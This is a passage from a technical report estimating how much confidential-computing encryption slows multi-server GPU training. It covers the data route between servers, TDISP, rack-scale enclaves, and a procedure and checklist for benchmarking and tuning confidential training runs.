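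Nobody appears to have published a measured slowdown for confidential training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, and each of the seven training runs compared in the previous section used a single server. Lee and colleagues argue that beyond eight GPUs, encryption on the CPUs becomes the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. The figures below are therefore estimates.

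### The route between two servers

In normal mode, the network card reads GPU memory directly over PCIe, and the card at the other end writes the data directly into the receiving GPU's memory, so the CPU never handles the data. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA, and *Survey of Disaggregated Memory* (2025) dates it to the Kepler generation of GPUs, more than a decade ago.

Confidential mode does not allow GPUDirect RDMA, because the network card is outside the enclave. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the feature as incompatible with confidential computing and do not include it among those that a future release might enable. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) also lists it as unsupported, and Asad and Grunseid report that it was still blocked on their B200 server in June 2026.

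Training software that cannot use GPUDirect RDMA normally falls back on pinned host memory that both the GPU and the network card can reach. This doesn't work in confidential mode either, because the GPU can reach host memory only through the driver's bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid describe the remaining route as GPU to CPU to CPU to GPU. *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on secure storage for confidential virtual machines, explains the part between the virtual machine and the network card, which needs a bounce buffer of its own. Put together, a piece of gradient travels from server A to server B like this:

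| Step | Movement of the data | Encryption work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU A writes it to the driver's bounce buffer | GPU A encrypts |
| 2 | The driver copies it into the virtual machine's private memory | CPU A decrypts |
| 3 | The virtual machine copies it to a shared buffer for the network card | CPU A encrypts |
| 4 | The card sends it to server B, where another card writes it to a shared buffer | None |
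| 5 | The virtual machine on server B copies it into private memory | CPU B decrypts |
| 6 | The driver copies it to its bounce buffer | CPU B encrypts |
| 7 | GPU B fetches it into protected memory | GPU B decrypts |

Each transfer takes six cryptographic operations, four of them on CPUs.

Steps 3 and 5 are the customer's responsibility, because NVIDIA's encryption covers only the link between CPU and GPU. A training program that skipped them would run faster, but the host and anyone tapping the network could read the gradients. A published figure for several servers would mean little unless readers knew whether the testers had included these steps.

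The speed of the whole route depends mostly on steps 2 and 6, the single-core copies that ran at about 3 GB/s on an H100 server and 10 GB/s on a B200 server. The encryption code that Lee and colleagues wrote for the CPU reached 1.82 GB/s, less than half the 4 GB/s they quote from NVIDIA. Software versions may account for some of the spread. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer, which encrypts faster because it uses the CPU's AVX-512 instructions.

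Even 10 GB/s may be too high an estimate for training. In an all-reduce, each GPU sends and receives at the same time, but Asad and Grunseid report separate speeds for each direction. If both directions share one core, each would get about 5 GB/s.

### An estimate for a 16-gigabyte gradient

Suppose many eight-GPU servers train a model with 8 billion weights using data parallelism. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 16 GB. A ring all-reduce across the servers sends almost twice that, or about 32 GB, out of each server. With one network card per GPU, each card sends about 4 GB per step.

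The estimate assumes a normal network speed of 50 GB/s per GPU in each direction (400 gigabits per second). This matches the Ethernet servers in the SemiAnalysis tests, whose network had an eighteenth of NVLink's bandwidth. VentureBeat gives Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 TB/s per GPU counting both directions, or 900 GB/s each way.

The table compares a long step, in which each GPU processes 32,768 tokens, with a short one of 2,048 tokens. At 600 trillion operations per second, the computation takes 2.6 seconds in the long step and 0.16 seconds in the short one. "Full overlap" means the exchange starts with the backward pass and runs alongside it.

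| Network speed per GPU | Time to send 4 GB | Slowdown of long step, no overlap | Slowdown of long step, full overlap | Slowdown of short step, no overlap | Slowdown of short step, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s (normal mode) | 0.08 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 GB/s | 0.4 s | 1.12 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 GB/s | 0.8 s | 1.27 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 GB/s | 1.3 s | 1.46 | 1.00 | 6.1 | 8.5 |

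The backward pass of the long step takes about 1.7 seconds, long enough for even the slowest exchange to finish within it. The short step's backward pass takes only 0.11 seconds. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass makes the short step's slowdown worse, because the exchange finishes within the backward pass in normal mode but outlasts it in confidential mode.

The number of tokens per step matters more than the size of the model, as it does within one server. For a model with P weights, each card sends P/2 bytes, which takes P/(2B) seconds at a bandwidth of B. The computation takes 6Pk/F seconds, as in the single-server estimate, for k tokens per GPU and F operations per second. The two times are equal when

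k = F/(12B)

This is 1,000 tokens per GPU at 50 GB/s, 5,000 at 10 GB/s and about 17,000 at 3 GB/s. A run that processes several times that many tokens between exchanges should lose little time to the network, provided the overlap works.

These slowdowns cover only the network. Slower kernel launches and slower NVLink exchanges inside each server come on top.

The host's memory could also become a bottleneck. Each outgoing byte crosses the memory bus about six times, because three copies are each written and then read, and each incoming byte does the same. With eight GPUs each sending and receiving 10 GB/s in each direction, that adds up to 960 GB/s, more than many two-socket servers can deliver. The processors' caches may absorb part of this traffic.

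Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers also have to choose which exchanges cross between servers. The exchanges in pipeline parallelism take the least time. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-weight model with 64 sequences per step, neighbouring stages pass 2.1 GB of activations forward and the same amount of gradient data back. Spread over eight network cards, each direction carries about 0.27 GB per card, which takes 27 milliseconds at 10 GB/s.

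Tensor parallelism takes the most communication time. In the same example, each GPU sent 481 GB per step, which would take about 48 seconds at 10 GB/s and almost 10 seconds at the normal network speed. This is a good reason to keep tensor parallelism within a server in either mode, and a stronger one in confidential mode.

### What TDISP would change

Two PCIe standards could remove most of the extra steps in moving data between a device and a confidential virtual machine. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves encryption into the hardware at each end of a PCIe link. TDISP lets the virtual machine check a device and admit it to the enclave. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer or encryption by the CPU.

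The GPU and the network card must both support TDISP to get its full benefit. If only the GPU does, one hardware-encrypted copy replaces steps 1 and 2 and another replaces steps 6 and 7, but the CPU still has to encrypt data for the network card. If both do, Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become available inside the enclave. The network card would still have to encrypt whatever it sends over the network, because TDISP protects only the PCIe links within each server.

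The direct route needs support from every part of the system:

| Part | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| CPU | Encrypt PCIe traffic and let admitted devices into private memory |
| GPU | Support TDISP and IDE, which NVIDIA promises for Blackwell but not Hopper |
| Network card | Support TDISP and IDE, and encrypt network traffic |
| PCIe switch, if there is one on the path | Pass IDE traffic through |
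| GPU driver and firmware | Offer a confidential mode without bounce buffers |
| Linux on the host | Set up the encrypted link with the CPU's security firmware |
| Linux in the virtual machine | Check each device before giving it access to private memory |

Some of these parts have existed for a while. Intel wrote that its Xeon 6 processors support its version, TDX Connect, but expected host operating-system support only later in 2025. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had a Xeon 6 processor, Blackwell GPUs and version 7.0.9 of the Linux kernel, but still described the hardware and driver support for TDISP as "not yet shipping on this stack". A customer who buys the right chips can therefore still have to use bounce buffers.

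NVIDIA's white paper is ambiguous about whether TDISP is available yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an available alternative when they list the Blackwell modes, but near the end they write that systems can use inline encryption "in the future". In October 2026, *CVM-Store* still described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available".

There also appear to be no published measurements of GPU training with TDISP switched on, on one server or several. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect inline encryption to be faster than bounce buffers but give no figure. If the direct route kept 90% of the normal network speed, the short step in the table above would take about 4% longer without overlap, compared with 130% longer at 10 GB/s. The 90% is an assumption based on encrypted NVLink, which keeps a similar share of its normal speed.

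A different design could remove the CPU's encryption work without TDISP. Gu and colleagues describe how two GPUs can exchange data over an untrusted link. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a staging buffer, and the receiving GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it. If GPUs on different servers could share a key and use the same method, the CPUs would only forward ciphertext, and the four CPU operations in the route above would disappear. NVIDIA's guides don't describe such a mode. In Protected PCIe, the operations guide rules out copies through host memory even between GPUs in the same server.

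### Enclaves the size of a rack

NVIDIA's other way to avoid the slow route is to put more GPUs in one enclave than Blackwell's limit of eight. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA describes it on its confidential computing product page as a single security domain that includes the connections between the chips. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus and calls it the first rack-scale confidential platform.

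A larger enclave keeps more of the traffic on NVLink, which VentureBeat puts at 3.6 TB/s per Rubin GPU, twice the Blackwell figure. It also reduces the network traffic per GPU. In the data-parallel example, 32 GB per step would still leave each enclave, but 72 network cards would share it instead of eight. Each would send 0.44 GB instead of 4 GB, which would take 44 milliseconds instead of 400 even over a slow 10 GB/s route.

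Training runs on thousands of GPUs would still need the network. According to NVIDIA's page on the Vera Rubin platform, racks connect over InfiniBand or Ethernet. The page also announces an installation in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 such racks. According to Spheron, a GPU cloud company, each Rubin GPU has 0.4 TB/s of network bandwidth. That figure probably counts both directions, so each direction would get 200 GB/s, four times the speed assumed above for Blackwell. The normal route would then be 20 times as fast as a 10 GB/s detour, compared with 5 times for Blackwell.

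The detour may be faster on Rubin, because the CPUs and GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's fast link between chips, instead of PCIe. Neither the product page nor NVIDIA's description of Confidential Bare Metal mentions network cards, so they leave open whether the cards can read GPU memory directly in confidential mode. Blackwell's switches cannot sum gradients in confidential mode, and NVIDIA doesn't specify whether Rubin's can, which would affect every large all-reduce inside the rack.

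NVIDIA claims that the rack performs nearly as well with encryption as without it, but gives no Rubin measurement to support this. The product page refers readers to the Blackwell inference benchmark for details. On 16 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Its summary of the result doesn't mention confidential mode, so the speedup is not evidence of how much encryption slows training.

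CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that NVIDIA's partners would start selling Rubin systems in the second half of the year, so any independent measurement would have to be very recent. Until someone publishes results for the same training run on a Rubin rack with confidential computing on and off, a customer has no good basis for choosing a slowdown factor and would have to run that comparison before committing to a budget.

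## Benchmarking and tuning a confidential training run

A customer can measure a job's slowdown by training the same model on the same server with confidential mode on and off, then dividing the step times. Small setup mistakes can badly distort the result. Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

### The procedure

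1. **Fix the job.** Use the same disk, model, data order, number format and software versions in both modes. Set the batch size by hand. Confidential mode reserves 700 MB of a B200's memory, so a program that fits its batch to the free memory could choose different batches in the two modes.
2. **Fix the host.** Tie the virtual machine's CPUs to physical cores and use the same CPU power settings throughout. NVIDIA asks for both in the test setup of its July 2026 benchmark. Yang and colleagues also kept the virtual machine on the processor nearest the GPU.
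3. **Choose the baseline** and give it its best settings, as described below.
4. **Reboot the machine**, then attest the GPU. According to NVIDIA, attestation fails if someone has left the GPU in its developer setting, so a pass rules that setting out.
5. **Train, discard the warm-up and time the rest.** The 80 to 100 steps that Verma and Drean timed are a reasonable number to copy.
6. **Switch only the confidential mode**, reboot and repeat.
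7. **Repeat the pair several times.** Report the median step time in each mode, the spread and the ratio of the medians.

A tester can't easily measure the CPU's share of the slowdown separately because, according to Yang and colleagues, a GPU has to be in confidential mode to work properly inside a confidential virtual machine.

Asad and Grunseid ran all their eight-GPU confidential tests first, then the normal ones. Alternating between the two modes is safer because gradual changes, such as the server warming up, then affect both about equally.

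### Choosing a fair baseline

The baseline should be whatever the customer would use without the GPU enclave. For most cloud customers that is a plain virtual machine. For a company with its own servers it may be bare metal, meaning no virtual machine.

*Confidential LLM Inference* measured language models running on Intel CPUs and found that a plain virtual machine had an overhead of 1.82% to 5.38% over bare metal, and that TDX added 3.02% to 7.01% to that. GPU training probably has less overhead, because the GPU does most of the computation. Slowdown factors multiply, so if a virtual machine takes 1.03 times as long as bare metal, and confidential mode takes 1.20 times as long as the virtual machine, the run takes about 1.24 times as long as on bare metal.

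The baseline should also keep every feature that the customer would normally use, even if confidential mode blocks it. The main examples are multicast and summing in the NVSwitch, and a less obvious one is large memory pages. TDX ignored the 1 GB pages that the testers had reserved and used 2 MB pages instead, which reduced performance by 3% to 5% in the CPU tests. Restricting the plain virtual machine to 2 MB pages removes this loss from the reported figure, but the customer's workload still runs slower.

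A third run can show how much of the slowdown comes from losing in-switch summing. In normal mode, setting NCCL_NVLS_ENABLE to 0 stops NCCL from summing in the switch. Suppose a step takes 400 milliseconds in normal mode, 440 in normal mode with in-switch summing off, and 480 in confidential mode. The slowdown to plan for is still a factor of 1.20, but half of the extra 80 milliseconds comes from losing in-switch summing, and faster launches can't recover it.

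Some server settings slow confidential mode more than normal mode. Sub-NUMA clustering, an Intel option that splits one processor's memory into regions, raised the overhead in the CPU tests from about 5% to 42% because the TDX and SGX drivers did not support it. The effect on GPU training should be much smaller, but the option could still slow the copies and launches that the CPU handles, so it is best left off for confidential runs.

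Customers who rent GPUs usually can't turn confidential mode on or off themselves. *Confidential LLM Inference* compared a confidential Azure instance type with a non-confidential one in its GPU tests, so its 4% to 8% loss may include differences between machines. Renting several instances of each type and alternating between them would show how large those differences are.

### Timing without the usual tools

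The CPU queues work for the GPU and moves on, so timing each step from the CPU may measure only how fast it queues work. Making the CPU wait for the GPU after every step fixes that but removes the overlap between steps. A good compromise is to time blocks of ten steps and wait only at the end of each block.

NVIDIA's GPU timer is unreliable in confidential mode. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed cudaEventElapsedTime, which PyTorch's GPU event timer depends on, as unsupported in that mode. Wall-clock time works whether confidential mode is on or off.

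Confidential computing also restricts profilers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer mode, CC-DevTools, that keeps the encryption and bounce buffers but allows access to the GPU's performance counters. Yang and colleagues used this mode with the profiler Nsight Systems. Another profiler, Nsight Compute, may not work even in this mode, since NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page rules out profiling in "any Confidential Computing mode".

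Because detailed tracing slows a run, Asad and Grunseid used traced runs only to find where the time went and measured throughput in separate runs. This is also good practice when tuning a training job. In full confidential mode, a tester can still profile the CPU inside the virtual machine, trace system calls, and label sections of the program to see how long the CPU spends in each.

### How many repeats

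Asad and Grunseid ran one inference test several times, and their results show how much a single pair of runs can mislead. The model, the eight GPUs, the load, and the prompt and answer lengths were the same each time.

| Measurement | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per mode | 2,572 tokens/s | 2,449 tokens/s | 4.8% |
| One run per mode, in another series | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% |
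| Median of five runs per mode | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% |
| Median of five runs per mode, second session | 2,582 tokens/s | 2,510 tokens/s | 2.8% |

The standard deviation within each mode was under 2%. At 2%, the performance loss calculated from one run per mode would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, as large as the loss itself. Averaging five runs per mode would reduce the error to about 1.3 points.

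Training speed may vary less than the speed of serving random requests, because each training step repeats nearly the same work. A tester can measure the variation by running normal mode three times before changing any settings. If those runs differ by 2%, the tester can't tell whether a fix that saves 1% works.

### Finding the cause of a loss

GPU utilisation and power draw give the first clues. Both are available without a profiler.

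| Symptom in confidential mode | Likely cause | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower utilisation and lower power | The GPU is waiting for the CPU | Increase the batch size |
| Same or higher utilisation, lower throughput | Exchanges between GPUs | Train on one GPU |
| 100% utilisation, lower throughput, higher power | Leftover GPU state | Reboot and run again |
| A few steps much slower than the rest | Checkpoints, logging or data loading | Time those steps separately |

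GPU utilisation can look high during slow exchanges because it measures the share of time that at least one kernel is running. NCCL's kernels count as running even while they wait for data from another GPU.

The evidence for the first two rows comes mainly from inference workloads. An unpatched server with a blocked readback had lower utilisation and drew less power in confidential mode. On eight GPUs with a patched server, Asad and Grunseid measured higher utilisation but lower throughput in confidential mode, and attributed this to NVLink encryption. In their training runs, utilisation was the same in both modes but the confidential run drew less power, so low power alone doesn't show that the CPU is at fault.

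The next step is to change one thing at a time, in both modes.

**Batch size.** Timing steps at two batch sizes is enough to split the time confidential mode adds into a fixed part and a part that grows with the batch. Suppose it adds 60 milliseconds to a step with four sequences per GPU and 70 milliseconds with eight. The growing part is 10 milliseconds per four sequences, and the fixed part is 50 milliseconds. With 16 sequences, the extra time should be about 90 milliseconds. If the normal step takes 200, 380 and 740 milliseconds at the three sizes, the slowdown factor falls from 1.30 to 1.18 to 1.12.

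If much of the extra time stays fixed as the batch size grows, that suggests kernel launches or, in data parallelism, the gradient exchange, whose size doesn't depend on the batch. If much of it grows with the batch size, that suggests tensor parallelism or input copies. Running the third batch size tests the prediction, which can fail if some of the extra time overlaps with computation.

**Number of GPUs.** Training on one GPU with the same batch per GPU removes the exchanges between GPUs. This test should use the same eight-GPU virtual machine, because kernel launches on Blackwell are slower in it than in a single-GPU one. If most of the slowdown remains, the exchanges aren't the main cause. A model that needs tensor parallelism to fit in memory can be cut to a few layers.

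**Input data.** Reusing one batch already in GPU memory removes the input copies. If this makes each training step much faster in confidential mode but not in normal mode, the encrypted input copies are slowing the run.

If larger gradient buckets shorten the training step only in confidential mode, the delay per exchange contributes to the slowdown. If they don't change the step time, the cause is more likely to be bandwidth, the loss of the switch, or something other than the exchanges.

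### Remedies, in the order to try them

The first two remedies below usually require only a change of settings, while the last may require reorganising the training program. Only the first has been tested in a published training run on real confidential hardware.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Tested in training | Tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch per GPU | Launches and gradient exchanges per token | Yes, image models on one H100 | Inference |
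| Fewer, larger exchanges | Fixed delay per exchange | Only with emulated encryption | No |
| CUDA graphs or compiled steps | Number of launches | No | Inference and microbenchmarks |
| Ordinary instead of pinned host memory | Time to copy inputs | No | Microbenchmarks and inference software |
| Narrower tensor parallelism | Traffic between GPUs | No | Inference |

Increasing the batch size is the best-supported change, because Yang and colleagues tested it in real training. In inference, Verma and Drean found that the extra time between tokens fell from 118% with one short request to 49% with 32 long ones. Memory limits the batch size, and a larger batch can change how well the model learns, so the learning rate may need adjusting. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before exchanging them, reduces the number of exchanges per token but not the number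 of kernel launches.

Larger gradient buckets reduce the number of exchanges, but will probably save little time on Blackwell. Lee and colleagues got their best result with 400 MB buckets, and 800 MB was slower. Trying two or three sizes takes little effort.

Recording the training step as CUDA graphs or compiling it matters most when the step has many short kernels. Verma and Drean found that running the vLLM inference engine without CUDA graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to its overhead. In training, the forward and backward passes are easiest to record when every batch has the same shape. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, can also merge several operations into one kernel. Both should help training, but by an unknown amount.

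Ordinary host memory is worth testing in place of pinned memory for image or video models on Blackwell. At the speeds Verma and Drean measured on a B300, copying a 154-megabyte batch of images would take about 38 milliseconds from pinned memory (4 GB/s) and 10 milliseconds from ordinary memory (15 GB/s). The pin_memory option of PyTorch's data loader controls which kind is used. The change may not help on the H100, where the two kinds of memory were equally slow. Programs that pin memory they have already allocated may fail, because NVIDIA doesn't allow this in confidential mode.

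Narrower tensor parallelism splits each layer across fewer GPUs. In one inference test, Asad and Grunseid got 94% of the eight-GPU throughput from four GPUs, with about half the confidential overhead. For training, eight GPUs could form two groups of four, with tensor parallelism inside each group and data parallelism between them. This layout adds a gradient exchange and works only if the model fits on four GPUs. The 94% figure comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses few of its weights per token, so a dense model would probably lose more throughput with half the GPUs.

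Evaluating a remedy for the slowdown takes two comparisons. Comparing confidential runs with and without the remedy shows whether it saves the customer time. Comparing confidential and normal runs that both use the remedy shows how much the GPU enclave still slows training. Lee and colleagues mixed the two by comparing a confidential run that used the best bucket size with a normal run that used the default. Yang and colleagues report that 16-bit numbers cut training time by an average of 27.7%, but their chart uses 32-bit training in normal mode as the reference. Much of that gain would appear without a GPU enclave.

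### A checklist for other people's figures

The last column applies the questions to NVIDIA's July 2026 benchmark. It describes its software in unusual detail but omits information that someone estimating a training run would need.

| Question | Why it matters | NVIDIA's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Is it training or inference? | Inference exchanges far less data per step | Inference only |
| Did the testers use real confidential hardware? | Emulated encryption can be many times slower | Yes, B300s |
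| How many GPUs shared one virtual machine, and how did the program split the work? | The split sets the traffic between GPUs | An eight-GPU server; no description of the split |
| What was the baseline? | A baseline without multicast hides part of the loss | A virtual machine, with symmetric memory off |
| Did only the confidential mode change? | Different machines or settings add their own differences | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
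| Which driver, libraries and patches? | One faulty NCCL version could slow a run by up to 10% | Full list, including patches |
| How large was the batch? | Small batches raise the percentage | 4 to 256 requests at once |
| Is the figure extra time or throughput loss? | A 27% increase in time is a 21% loss of throughput | Throughput loss, with time per token alongside |
| Did the testers repeat the runs? | Single runs can be off by several points | No repeats or spread published |
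| Are the absolute speeds available? | A slow program can have a low slowdown factor | No, only percentage changes |
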